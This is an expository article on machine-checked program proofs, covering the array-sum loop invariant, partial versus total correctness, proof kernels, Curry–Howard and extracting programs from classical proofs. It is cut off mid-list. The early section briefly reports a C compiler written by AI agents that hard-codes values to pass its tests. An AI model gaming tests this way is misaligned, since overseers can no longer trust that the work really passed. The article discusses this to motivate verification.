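# Machine-checked proofs of program correctness: how code and proof correspond, and what such proofs can guarantee about safety

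## Programs, specifications and machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is the branch of computer science in which people prove theorems about programs. A program is a text with exact rules for running it, so whether it always gives the right answer is in principle a mathematical question that a proof can settle. Alan Turing sketched such a proof in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned the idea into a general method in the late 1960s. Later researchers built software that checks the proofs and have used it to prove theorems about compilers, an operating system and cryptographic libraries.

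Most programmers rely on testing rather than proof. They run the program on some inputs, compare the results with what they expected, and fix the code if they differ. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), estimated that testing often took more than half the time of a project, after which the programmer "believes that it will always work". Testing finds many faults, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. An array (a numbered row of values in memory) of ten 32-bit numbers can have 2³²⁰ different contents, about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which is too many to test. More systematic tools cover more cases. For example, course notes from the University of Washington (2026) describe a checker that examines every path through a loop up to a fixed number of passes. Its result is exact up to that number but doesn't apply to longer runs. If the number of passes depends on an input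 with no upper limit, no fixed number is large enough to cover every run.

A proof covers all inputs at once, just as the proof that two odd numbers add up to an even one covers numbers nobody has ever written down. This difference from testing matters more when whoever writes the code can tailor it to the tests. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a 2026 essay on the site of Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean proof assistant, describes a C compiler that a team of AI agents wrote in two weeks. The compiler contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. The essay's lesson is that nobody can game a proof this way. That is right as far as inputs go, but somebody still has to choose the statement to prove.

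### Exact meanings

Proving a program correct requires exact definitions of its task and of how its code behaves. A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. A formal semantics defines mathematically what each construct of a programming language or processor does.

Even the result of addition can depend on the machine. A computer stores whole numbers in a fixed number of digits, so there is a largest one, max. Hoare listed three conventions for max + 1: the program halts, the result stays at max, or it wraps round to 0. He also gave nine axioms of arithmetic, such as x + y = y + x, that hold for nonnegative numbers under all three. A proof that uses only those axioms holds under any of these conventions. A proof that depends on wrapping round must include that convention among its assumptions, and it fails on a machine that works differently.

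Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, proposed that one could define a programming language by specifying what counts as a valid proof about its programs, independently of any processor for the language. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, dates the birth of formal semantics to this proposal, though Floyd credited John McCarthy with similar work on a different kind of language.

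### Adding up an array

Floyd's first example was a loop that sums the elements of an array, and it remains a standard exercise. In the programming language C it looks like this:

```
unsigned sum(unsigned a[], int n) {
  int i = 0;
  unsigned s = 0;
  while (i < n) {
    s = s + a[i];
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return s;
}
```

The variable `i` counts positions, starting from 0, and `s` holds the running total. On the array 1, 2, 3, 4 the total goes through 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the function returns 10.

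Its specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, which the caller must guarantee before the function starts, is that `a` is the address of n readable numbers and n lies between 0 and 2³¹ − 1, the largest value that fits in `i`. The postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes, is that it returns T(n) and leaves the array unchanged, where T(i) is the total of the first i elements, so T(0) = 0 and T(i + 1) = T(i) + a[i]. Unsigned 32-bit arithmetic in C wraps round at 2³², so all equations between totals here hold up to multiples of 2³². *Verif_sumarray*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, gives a complete machine-checked proof that a nearly identical function meets this specification.

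The modern notation for such a claim is the Hoare triple {P} c {Q}, which means that if P is true before the command c starts, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

The difficulty is the loop, because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. The answer is a loop invariant, a property that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For the array sum it is

0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = T(i).

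In words, `s` is always the total of the elements that the loop has already visited. Three checks now suffice.

*At the start*, i = 0 and s = 0. The precondition gives 0 ≤ n, and the total of no elements is 0, so the invariant holds.

*Across one pass*, suppose that the invariant holds and that i < n, since otherwise the body would not run. Position i is then inside the array, so reading a[i] is legitimate. The new value of `s` is T(i) + a[i], which is T(i + 1). The new value of `i` is i + 1, which is at most n because i was less than n. So the invariant holds again for the new values. (Between the two assignments it is usually false. It only has to be true each time the program reaches the loop test.)

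*At the end*, the test i < n has failed, so i ≥ n. The invariant includes i ≤ n, so i = n and s = T(n), the value the function should return.

This argument holds whatever the array's length or contents. In a 1949 talk that Leroy's lecture reproduces, Turing explained why it helps to divide a check into parts. Someone checking a long addition from the total alone must do it in one sitting because of the carries, but if the sum of each column is written down, they can check the columns separately. Similarly, a loop invariant lets the checker verify a single typical pass instead of an unlimited number of passes.

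A machine can do much of this. Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards. For Q to hold after x := e, Q with e in place of x must hold before. In the loop body, the goal is s = T(i) at the end. Before `i = i + 1` that goal becomes s = T(i + 1), and before `s = s + a[i]` it becomes s + a[i] = T(i + 1). This leaves an implication that contains no program code: if s = T(i), then s + a[i] = T(i + 1). Formulas like this, which are computed from a program and together suffice for it to meet its specification, are called verification conditions. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* contains the same array sum. The user writes the invariant in one line, the tool generates the conditions for the start, each pass and the end of the loop, and an automatic prover proves them all. Floyd foresaw this arrangement in 1967.

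Choosing the invariant is the harder part. The weaker property 0 ≤ i ≤ n also holds after every pass, but at the end it implies only that i = n, which doesn't determine the total. AI systems have begun to do some of this work too. According to de Moura's essay, Anthropic's Claude Code can infer most of the auxiliary invariants for simpler distributed protocols within minutes.

### Right answers and stopping

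Because a Hoare triple includes the condition "and c finishes", a program can satisfy it without ever finishing. If both statements are deleted from the loop body, every check above still succeeds: the invariant holds at the start, an empty pass preserves it, and if the loop ends, then i = n and s = T(n). But the program now runs forever on any array with at least one element.

The three checks establish partial correctness, which means that if the program stops, the answer is right. Total correctness also requires termination, meaning that the program does stop. *VST Floyd*, a description of the proof tools behind the Software Foundations chapter, states that their logic is one of partial correctness, so the textbook's theorem about the array sum does not prove that the function ever returns.

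We can prove that a loop terminates by finding a quantity that cannot decrease forever and showing that each pass decreases it. For the original loop, n − i works. It is positive whenever the body runs, and each pass lowers it by one, so there are exactly n passes. With the emptied body, n − i never changes, so the proof fails, as it should. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre adds this quantity to the array-sum program as a single line next to the invariant, for a verification tool to check. Turing had also used a decreasing quantity, and remarked that it gives an upper limit on the running time.

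Termination cannot always be guaranteed. Floyd's example was a program that searches for proofs, which no one can guarantee will halt on every statement without making the program weaker. Hoare thought it generally better to prove partial correctness and the absence of infinite loops, and to rely on the machine for a warning when it runs out of memory or exceeds some other limit. Some programs, such as operating systems, should run until somebody turns them off. A postcondition is of little use for these programs, so the theorem worth proving is that some invariant holds for as long as they run.

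### Letting a machine check the proof

Hoare's paper includes a twelve-line formal proof for a small division program. He called the proof "excessively tedious". Proofs about real software run to many thousands of lines, and a human reader would miss errors in them. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer checks. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle. The user states a theorem and then enters commands, called tactics, that build the proof piece by piece. In the Software Foundations proof, a tactic named `forward` moves the argument past one statement of the C code at a time. When it reaches the line that reads from the array, it stops with an error and continues only after the user has proved that i is within bounds.

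Tactics are complicated and may contain bugs, but these do little harm because the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid, must check the proofs that tactics produce. According to De Moura's essay, a kernel should be a few thousand lines of code. Kernels can also have bugs, so developers have written independent ones for Lean in several languages. Slides from a June 2026 talk by the Lean project note that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

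According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel's approval means that the theorem, as stated, follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file and its imports declare. Users can print the list of axioms behind a theorem, and a skipped step shows up there as an extra axiom. No kernel can check whether the statement means what its readers think it means. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. For this class, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file, build the proof in isolation from the rest of the system, and check the result against that file, if possible with more than one kernel.

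The trusted base of a verified claim is everything that must be right for the claim to hold but has not itself been proved. For the array sum in C, it includes the kernel, the logic the kernel implements, and the formal semantics of C. It also includes the compiler and the processor, unless someone has proved theorems about them as well. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives such a list for seL4, an operating-system core with proofs in Isabelle, and notes that even mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world.

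The specification itself needs scrutiny. If the array sum is called on two elements, each equal to 2³¹, the true total is 2³², which wraps round to 0. The function returns 0, which meets its specification exactly. Software Foundations therefore warns that a caller will probably have to prove that the total fits in 32 bits before the theorem is of much use.

In a larger case, an AI agent proved a theorem in Lean in 2026 about its own version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The theorem is that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, for all data under a gibibyte and at every compression level. De Moura's essay rightly presents this as a surprising achievement. But the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a compressor that stored its input at full length would also satisfy it.

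### Two ways to join a program to its proof

In all the examples so far, the program and the proof are separate objects. The C function existed first, somebody then proved a theorem about it, and the function runs the same without the proof. This design has the advantage of working on ordinary code, including code written without proof in mind, but it requires a formal semantics for the language used.

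In another design, the program is itself a proof. Lynn's *Bug-free Code* explains this with sorting. A type tells a compiler what kind of value an expression has, and in some languages it can be as detailed as a theorem. One such type amounts to "for every array of integers A there is a sorted version of A". Writing a program of that type proves the statement, so any such program that passes the compiler's type check sorts correctly. This rests on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches propositions with types, and proofs with programs of those types. For the array sum, the type would be "for every array there is a number s that equals its total", and a program of that type would produce the number together with evidence that it is correct.

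Lynn acknowledges two drawbacks. The language can no longer express every possible computation, and the programmer must spell out the correctness argument in detail while writing the code. The method also does not protect against a wrong specification. A program that correctly reverses a string is no help to someone who wanted to detect palindromes.

The two designs are easy to confuse in Lean, where code and proofs share one language. The array sum in Lean's tutorial has a type that amounts to "takes an array of numbers, returns a number", and a function that always returned 7 would have that type too. A separate theorem states that the sum is correct, so the example follows the same design as the C example, even though the theorem's proof is itself a Lean expression with its own type. The two designs require different theorems to get from source code to a running machine.

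Hoare already treated a proof about source code as only part of what was needed. Once people had established the correctness of a program, its compiler and the hardware, he wrote, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the results. For a program that sums an array, that covers nearly everything that matters. The safety of a system that chooses its own actions is a claim about events outside the computer, over a long time, and perhaps after the system has replaced parts of its own code. A Hoare triple about the current source code covers only a small part of this. Which theorems would someone have to prove and combine to get from "this code meets its specification" to "this system is safe"?

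## How proofs correspond to programs

The Curry–Howard correspondence matches propositions with types and proofs with programs. A program can therefore itself be a proof, and when it is, no separate argument is needed to show that the code matches the theorem. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* describes a deeper level of the correspondence, where each way of simplifying a proof corresponds to a way of running the program.

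The match is easiest to see under a strict view of what a proof is. The intuitionists, followers of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, accepted only constructive proofs. A constructive proof of "A or B" shows which of the two holds, and a constructive proof that a number exists produces the number. Wadler illustrates this with a Gilbert and Sullivan opera in which a woman learns that she is married to one of two gondoliers, but nobody can tell her which. An intuitionist would reject the claim until somebody identified the husband.

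### The rules

In the 1920s and 1930s, Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov worked out what a construction must be for each logical connective. Their answers also describe familiar kinds of data.

| Proposition | What a proof of it is | How to use the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B | apply it to a proof of A |
| A and B | a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B | take either part |
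| A or B | a tagged value: "left" with a proof of A, or "right" with a proof of B | look at the tag and handle each case |
| for every x, P(x) | a function that turns any x into a proof of P(x) | apply it to a particular x |
| there is an x with P(x) | a pair: a value t and a proof of P(t) | take out t and the proof about it |
| False | nothing | conclude anything |

To prove "A implies B", a logician assumes A and derives B. To write a function from type A to type B, a programmer names an input x of type A and writes an expression of type B that may use x. The assumption corresponds to the variable x, and concluding B from "A implies B" and A is the same as calling the function on an argument. The function x ↦ x, which returns its input, therefore proves that A implies A. "Not A" means that A implies False, so it needs no separate rule. Since False has no proofs, a function from A to False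 can exist only if A has no proofs.

Anyone with a compiler for the language Haskell can watch this happen. As *Bug-free Code* points out, two ready-made Haskell functions, `const` and `ap`, have types that match two standard axioms about implication:

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The expression `ap const const` has type A → A, so it is a proof of "A implies A" from the two axioms. The compiler checks the proof when it checks the type.

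The rows for "every" and "there is" require types that mention particular values, called dependent types. For example, "n = 2k" has to be a type that depends on n and k. In *A Theory of Types*, Martin-Löf (1971) gives the example of proving that a number is not prime by giving two numbers greater than 1 and a computation showing that their product is that number. For 91, the two numbers are 7 and 13.

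Running a program simplifies the proof it represents. For example, the function z ↦ (second z, first z) swaps the two parts of a pair. Read as a proof, it derives "A and B" from "B and A". Given a proof x of A and a proof y of B, the direct proof of "A and B" is the pair (x, y). A roundabout proof applies the swap to (y, x), which is a proof of "B and A". Running this program substitutes (y, x) for z, giving (second (y, x), first (y, x)), and then picks out the parts, giving (x, y). The expression at each stage is a valid proof of "A and B", and the last is the direct proof.

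Proof by induction corresponds to recursion, in which a function calls itself. An inductive proof that P holds for every natural number consists of a proof F of P(0) and a function G that turns a number n and a proof of P(n) into a proof of P(n + 1). Howard (1969), in *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, makes F and G the inputs to a recursive function. At 3, this function computes G(2, G(1, G(0, F))), the same steps a reader would follow to check that P(3) holds. Howard also proved that every program in his system simplifies to a form that allows no further steps, so a completed proof that some number has a property always simplifies to a particular number paired with a proof that it has the property.

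### Origins

In 1934 the American logician Haskell Curry noticed that the types of certain basic functions look like axioms about implication. According to Klev's *Propositions as Types*, Curry only hinted at the correspondence in 1934, and showed it properly in a 1958 book with Robert Feys. William Howard extended it to the other connectives and to arithmetic in notes he circulated privately in 1969 and published in 1980. Howard had wanted to interpret all of intuitionistic mathematics, but judged his notion of construction "certainly too crude" for that.

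The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn reached the same idea independently while designing Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. He conceived Automath in 1968, and it became the first working theorem prover, according to *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022). Per Martin-Löf, whom Howard inspired directly, treated "proposition" and "type" as a single notion and built a general theory of constructive mathematics on it. In the 1980s Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet developed the system that became Coq, now Rocq.

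### A proof that halves numbers

The theorem that every natural number is even or odd illustrates the correspondence. Formally, for every natural number n, either there is a k with n = 2k, or there is a k with n = 2k + 1.

The proof is by induction. For n = 0, take k = 0. Then 0 = 2 · 0, so 0 is even. Suppose the theorem holds for m, and consider m + 1. If m = 2k, then m + 1 = 2k + 1, so m + 1 is odd with the same k. If m = 2k + 1, then m + 1 = 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1), so m + 1 is even with k + 1 in place of k.

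By the rules in the table, a proof of this theorem is a function that takes n and returns a tagged value. The tag is "even" or "odd", and the value is a pair containing k and a proof of the equation. Written as a function, the argument above becomes:

```
half 0       = even (0, proof that 0 = 2·0)
half (m + 1) = case half m of
    even (k, p)  →  odd  (k,     proof from p that m + 1 = 2·k + 1)
    odd  (k, p)  →  even (k + 1, proof from p that m + 1 = 2·(k + 1))
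```

Each line comes from one sentence of the proof. The induction hypothesis, "suppose that the theorem holds for m", becomes the call `half m`, and the two cases become the two branches.

The value k is n divided by 2, rounded down, so the proof is also a program for halving. For n = 5, it computes the answers for 0 through 5 in order, which are even 0, odd 0, even 1, odd 1, even 2 and odd 2. The last answer is right because 5 = 2 · 2 + 1. The proof builds the equations in the same order. Adding one to both sides of 0 = 2 · 0 gives 1 = 2 · 0 + 1, and adding one again gives 2 = 2 · 1.

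A different proof of the same theorem gives a different program. Such a proof could start from two base cases, 0 and 1, and show that if the theorem holds for m, it holds for m + 2, with the same tag and with k + 1 in place of k. For n = 5, the resulting program calls itself on 3 and then on 1, and returns odd 2 after two recursive calls instead of five. The choice of proof would matter little to a mathematician, but it matters to someone who wants a usable program, because the second program makes about half as many recursive calls.

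### Separating propositions from data

The equations in `half` have no use at run time. Proof assistants therefore separate propositions from data. In Rocq, propositions belong to a category called Prop, and data such as numbers and lists belong to one called Set. Extraction turns a proof or a definition into a program in another language, usually OCaml, by keeping the data and deleting the propositions.

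For this to work, the user must say which parts of a theorem are data. Rocq has two versions of "or" and two of "there is". The ordinary versions are propositions, so if the theorem used only those, extraction would delete the halving program along with everything else. In the other versions, the tag and the value k are data, and only the equation n = 2k is a proposition. Rocq's manual explains that extraction simplifies the resulting types too, so that a number paired with an erased proof becomes a plain number. With readable names for the tags, the halving proof yields this OCaml program, where `O` stands for zero and `S m` for m + 1:

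```
let rec half n = match n with
  | O   -> Even O
  | S m -> (match half m with
            | Even k -> Odd k
            | Odd k  -> Even (S k))
```

The extracted program contains no part of the proof. Its type specifies only that it takes a number and returns a tagged number, so a function that always returned `Even O` would have the same type. The evidence that the program halves numbers correctly is in the Rocq development it was extracted from, and that evidence relies on the assumption that extraction preserved the program's meaning.

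Erasure also removes conditions on how other code may use a function. *Extraction erases Props* describes a division function in Coq that takes two numbers and a proof that the second is not zero. Coq code cannot call it without that proof. The extracted OCaml function takes only the two numbers, and the OCaml compiler will accept a hand-written call that passes zero. The theorem still holds for every call whose second number is not zero, but a person now has to make sure that hand-written calls meet this condition.

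Erasure is not the only reason to keep propositions apart. De Bruijn first made "type" and "proposition" synonyms in Automath and then ran into trouble, as Paulson (2023), in *Propositions as types*, recounts. One of his examples was the logarithm, which only exists for positive numbers. If the function takes a number and a proof that it is positive, then the logarithm of 3 has to be written log(3, p), where p proves that 3 > 0. With another proof q, log(3, q) is a different expression, although the value obviously doesn't depend on the proof. De Bruijn's remedy was to declare all proofs of the same proposition equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance. (He had a second reason, to do with classical logic: an axiom that is harmless for propositions turns, for types, into a form of the axiom of choice.)

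But proof irrelevance cannot apply to everything. If all proofs of "n is even or n is odd" were equal, the answers "even" and "odd" would be equal, and the halving program could not distinguish them. Rocq avoids this by not letting a function that returns data check which side of an ordinary "or" was proved, so any information a program needs at run time must be defined as data from the start.

### What exactly matches what

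Derivations in a particular logic correspond one-to-one with typed expressions in a particular programming calculus, provided the derivations record which assumptions they use. For example, the functions x ↦ (y ↦ x) and x ↦ (y ↦ y) both have type A → (A → A), but the first returns its first input and the other its second. The derivation "assume A, assume A again, conclude A" does not specify which assumption the conclusion uses, so it could correspond to either function. Wadler's version of the logic labels every assumption, so the two functions correspond to two distinct derivations.

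Different logics correspond to different calculi. Second-order logic, which allows statements about all propositions, corresponds to a calculus with functions that work uniformly for every type. The logician Jean-Yves Girard and the computer scientist John Reynolds discovered this calculus independently, and the generic types in Java and C# derive from it. Wadler takes such coincidences as evidence that people discovered these systems rather than invented them.

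A program proves its own type, which is usually a weaker claim than the ones people want to make about the program. The type of the Lean array sum amounts to the proposition "if there is an array of numbers, there is a number". In *Purpose of proof*, Edward Z. Yang says that a program is a proof, but "a proof of the wrong thing".

A stronger proof needs a stronger type, such as the sorting type in *Bug-free Code*, and a program of that type has to contain the argument for its own correctness. Most people who verify software with a proof assistant don't attempt this for the whole program. They prove that a mathematical description of the system meets its specification, as Avigad (2020) describes in *Foundations*. The proof may be a typed expression, but the system is just an object that the theorem describes.

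### Why proofs must not loop

In ordinary programming languages, even the weak guarantee that a function's result has the declared type applies only if the function returns, just as a Hoare triple guarantees the right answer only if the program stops. A function may call itself, and the type checker assumes while checking the body that the function already has its declared type. The definition f(x) = f(x) therefore passes for any output type, although f never returns.

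If a proof language allows a function f that endlessly calls itself on the same argument, f can be given the output type False, and applying it to any input then proves False. *Library Coinductive*, a chapter of Adam Chlipala's textbook on Coq (now called Rocq), shows that a single line of this kind would prove any proposition. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) switch off Rocq's check on recursion, define such a function, and use it to prove False. Since anything follows from False, they could then prove that an unsafe program is safe.

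Howard shows that every program in his system simplifies to a final form, and that no program in final form can have the type m = n for two different numbers m and n. If a proof of 0 = 1 existed, simplifying it would end in such a program, so there is no proof of 0 = 1 and the system is consistent.

Proof assistants therefore admit a recursive function only with a guarantee that the recursion ends. In the simplest case, each call is on a smaller piece of the input, as when `half (m + 1)` calls `half m`, and Rocq recognizes the pattern automatically. Other functions need a proof, such as one that counts the binary digits of n by calling itself on half of n rather than on n − 1. Coq's *Well-founded Recursion using Equations* explains the general method, in which the user chooses an ordering where nothing can decrease forever, such as < on the natural numbers, and proves that every recursive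 call is on a smaller argument. This is the same idea as the decreasing quantity n − i for the array sum, but here the proof of termination is compulsory.

This restriction prevents such languages from expressing every possible computation. It also excludes programs meant to run forever, unless the language provides for them separately. Rocq allows definitions of infinite sequences if each step produces an element before the definition refers to itself. It accepts an endless sequence of zeros defined as "0, followed by this sequence", but rejects a sequence defined only as "this sequence". The rule also rejects some harmless definitions. Chlipala gives a function that repeats elements of a sequence and always produces output, but fails the check because of how it is written. He argues that a more permissive check would accept the function but would be harder to understand, and that a mistake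 in the check could make the logic inconsistent.

These limits apply to the language used to write proofs, not to the programs the proofs are about. One can still prove things in Rocq about the C array sum with its loop body deleted, because the C program is data there and a formal semantics describes how it runs. "This program never finishes on a nonempty array" is then an ordinary theorem.

### Whether machine-checked proof needs the correspondence

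Quanta Magazine's *The Deep Link Equating Math Proofs and Computer Programs* (2023) credits the correspondence, also known as propositions as types, with "the birth of proof assistants". Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, disagrees. He writes that many people wrongly believe that most modern proof assistants are based on this principle, or even that no computer could handle logic without it. By his account, the literal version proved unworkable in Automath, the first system to try it, and all the main proof assistants now distinguish propositions from types. He considers the principle beautiful and theoretically fruitful, but says that proof assistants don't use it.

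The strongest evidence that one can do without it is a design that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s for a system called LCF. The kernel of an LCF-style system defines a data type called `thm`, for theorem, and the programming language's type checker ensures that only functions in the kernel can create values of that type directly. Each of these functions carries out one rule of the logic. For example, one of them takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B", and it stops with an error if the two don't fit together. Even if a user's tactic is long and badly written, any `thm` it returns is a theorem, because it can only have come from the rules.

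Types are important in this design, but they don't represent propositions as they do under Curry–Howard. Every theorem has the same type, `thm`, whatever it claims. The system carries out the proof as the program runs and needs to keep only the conclusion. Isabelle follows this design, so the seL4 proofs rest on it too. Paulson is clearly right that machine-checked proof doesn't require propositions as types.

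His claim that proof assistants do not use the principle at all is harder to accept for Rocq. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that Rocq's tactics build an expression, and that Rocq counts a theorem as proved when the kernel has checked that this expression has the type of the theorem's statement. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, as it is in Lean. This remains true even though propositions have their own category, Prop, because a proposition in Prop is still a type and its proofs are still expressions of that type. These systems have, however, given up Heyting's idea that the construction inside a proof always matters. Once all proofs of a proposition count as equal, the construction is lost, and Paulson says that this "utterly destroys" the intuitionistic conception of truth.

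Part of the disagreement is about what "Curry–Howard" means. In an exchange on an Isabelle mailing list, Talia Ringer, a researcher on proof engineering, uses the term to mean that any logic can be viewed as a type system, and thinks most people now use it this way. Paulson thinks the term has drifted too far from the original observation about similar formal systems.

In Rocq, a finished proof is an object that people can store, send to others and check again with a different program. An LCF theorem is a value in the memory of the program that derived it, so unless the system also recorded the steps, it provides no evidence to anyone who doesn't trust that program. This difference may not matter much to a mathematician working alone, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs evidence that a stranger's code is safe to run.

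## Proofs that show existence without a computation

The proof that every number is even or odd became a halving program because it constructs the half at every step. Much of ordinary mathematics instead uses nonconstructive proofs, which establish that something exists but give no method for producing it. The standard example is a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. An irrational number, such as √2, is one that no fraction equals.

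The proof has two cases, depending on whether √2^√2 is rational. If it is rational, take a = b = √2. If it is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2. Then a^b = √2^(√2 · √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational. One of the two cases must hold, so there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational.

This proof gives two candidate pairs without showing which one works. A much harder theorem, which Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved independently in 1934, implies that √2^√2 is irrational, so the second pair is right. The original theorem also has an easy constructive proof. If a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, then a^b = 3. The exponent b is irrational because if it were a fraction p/q, then 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one. So this theorem can be proved constructively even though the first proof was not constructive, but some theorems have no constructive proof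 at all.

### Where the extracted program gets stuck

The first proof relies on excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, at the point where it splits into cases. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof of "A or B" is a tagged value, so the proof read as a program looks like this:

```
pair = case em ("√2^√2 is rational") of
    left p   →  (√2, √2)
    right q  →  (√2^√2, √2)
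```

To choose a branch, the computer needs the tag that `em` returns. But in a proof assistant based on types, an axiom is only a constant with a type and no definition, as Monniaux and Boulmé explain. O'Connor (2010) writes in *Classical Mathematics for a Constructive World* that evaluation can get stuck at the axiom because it has no computational interpretation.

No definition of `em` as a program can fix this. Suppose a program `em` took any proposition and returned the correct tag. Applied to the proposition "program u stops when given its own text as input", it would determine whether u stops on that input. We could then write a program c that reads a text u, applies `em` to this proposition, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "does not stop". Given its own text, c would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction. So no such program exists.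 Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

The same obstacle rules out constructive proofs of some simple theorems. One example, from Powell's *Sequential algorithms and the computational content of classical proofs* (2018), is that for every program u there is a number x such that either x encodes a completed run of u on its own text, or no number does. Classically this is obvious. If there is a completed run, let x be its code, and otherwise let x be 0. But a program that computed such an x from u would let us solve the halting problem, because we could check whether x encodes a completed run.

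One version of excluded middle needs no axiom and runs everywhere. O'Connor defines a weak "or", in which "A or B" means that A and B are not both false. The weak "P or not P" then says that "not P" and "not not P" cannot both hold. Its proof is a short program that takes a proof f of "not P" and a proof g of "not not P" and returns g(f), a contradiction. The proof returns no tag showing which side holds, so a program cannot use it to choose between two numbers. It can still be used to prove any statement that permits proof by contradiction. O'Connor shows that this includes every statement built from decidable facts (those a program can check) with "and", "implies", "for every" and the weak connectives, and estimates that this fragment suffices for essentially all of classical number theory and most of analysis.

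### Programs that withdraw an answer

Classical mathematicians use several principles that constructive logic lacks, including excluded middle. These principles differ in the extent to which a computer can run them.

| Principle | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Excluded middle | Every proposition is either true or false. |
| Double-negation elimination | If "not P" leads to a contradiction, then P holds. |
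| Markov's principle | If a program can test P(n) for each number n, and P(n) cannot fail for every n, then P(n) holds for some n. |
| Dependent choice | If every element of a nonempty set is related to at least one element, then there is an infinite sequence in which each element is related to the next. |
| Full choice | For any family of nonempty sets there is a function that selects an element from each. |

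According to Miquel's *Existential Witness Extraction in Classical Realizability and via a Negative Translation* (2011), until the 1990s logicians studied the computational content of classical proofs only by translating them into constructive ones. In 1990 Timothy Griffin showed that an instruction already present in some programming languages has the type of a classical law.

The instruction is call/cc, short for "call with current continuation". The continuation is the rest of the computation, meaning whatever the program will do with the value it is about to receive. call/cc saves the continuation as a function k and passes k to a piece of code. If that code later calls k with a value v, the computer abandons what it is doing, returns to the saved point, and carries on as if v had been the result there. The type of call/cc is ((A → B) → A) → A. As a proposition this is Peirce's law, which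 is true classically but has no constructive proof. With it, a programmer can define excluded middle:

```
em P = callcc (k ↦ right (p ↦ k (left p)))
```

Let P be the proposition that a program u stops, and suppose that u stops after 40 steps. A computation that uses `em P` goes as follows.

1. The computation reaches `em P` and needs a tag. call/cc saves the state at this point as k.
2. `em P` returns "right", meaning that u never stops. It has not run u. The evidence attached to the tag is the function p ↦ k (left p).
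3. The computation continues in the branch for programs that never stop. If it finishes without using the evidence, its result stands.
4. Suppose that the computation comes across a record p of u stopping after 40 steps. In this branch the record contradicts the evidence, so the computation applies the evidence to p.
5. This calls k with "left p". The computer discards everything since step 2 and returns to the saved point, where the result of `em P` is now "left", with p as the proof. The computation continues in the other branch, this time with genuine evidence that u stops.

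This does not solve the halting problem, because "right" means only that the computation has not yet produced a completed run of u. The program for irrational powers now runs too, and returns the pair (√2^√2, √2). It would switch to (√2, √2) only if given a fraction equal to √2^√2. No such fraction exists, so the answer never changes, though the program contains no proof that √2^√2 is irrational.

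Double-negation elimination works similarly. A proof of "not not P" is a function g that turns any refutation of P into a contradiction. The program saves its current state as k and passes k to g as if k were a refutation of P. Since a contradiction has no proofs, g has nothing to return and can only proceed by applying k to some proof p of P. The program then returns to the saved point with p as the result.

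Powell describes the same behaviour without any jumps, using an interpretation that the logician Georg Kreisel published in 1951. For the theorem about program u and the number x, Kreisel asked for an x that is right against a given objection, rather than against every objection. The objections come from a function f, which maps each proposed x to a number that supposedly encodes a completed run. The procedure first proposes 0 and computes f(0). If f(0) does not encode a completed run, the objection fails and 0 stands. If it does, the procedure changes the answer to x = f(0), which encodes a completed run. This procedure is computable whatever f is, and Kreisel proved that every theorem of this form in classical arithmetic has such a procedure.

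The cost of running classical logic is partly lost work, since each jump throws away a stretch of computation. The result can also depend on how one runs the proof. Avigad (2009), in *The Computational Content of Classical Arithmetic*, points out that different methods extract different witnesses from the same classical proof, whereas they tend to agree on constructive proofs. (A witness is a particular object that shows an existence claim to be true.)

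### When the witness is always correct

Miquel ran a small example on a computer. The theorem is that some number x satisfies f(x) ≤ f(g(x)), where f(x) = |x − 1000| and g(x) = 2x + 1. It has a short classical proof. Since the values of f are natural numbers, f takes its lowest value at some x, so f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y, including y = g(x). The proof relies on the minimum principle, which is nonconstructive because no program can locate the lowest value of an arbitrary function by evaluating it at finitely many points.

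The program from this proof first proposes x = 0 as the point where f is lowest. The proof then uses that claim at g(0) = 1. But f(1) = 999 is less than f(0) = 1000, so the computer jumps back and proposes 1. It continues through 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511 to 1023. There f(1023) = 23 and f(g(1023)) = f(2047) = 1047, so the required inequality holds and the program stops. It used call/cc once and jumped back ten times. None of the eleven proposals was the lowest point of f, which is x = 1000. The final answer is still correct, because the program could check f(x) ≤ f(g(x)) directly.

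Harvey Friedman found a general reason for this in the 1970s, with a translation that needs no special instruction. Constructively, "not A" means that A implies False. Friedman replaced False with an arbitrary proposition R, so that "not A" becomes "A implies R". For this section, call that "R-not A". The translation then rewrites a classical formula from the inside out:

- An equation E becomes R-not R-not E.
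- "A or B" becomes R-not (R-not A and R-not B).
- "There is an x with A(x)" becomes R-not (for every x, R-not A(x)).
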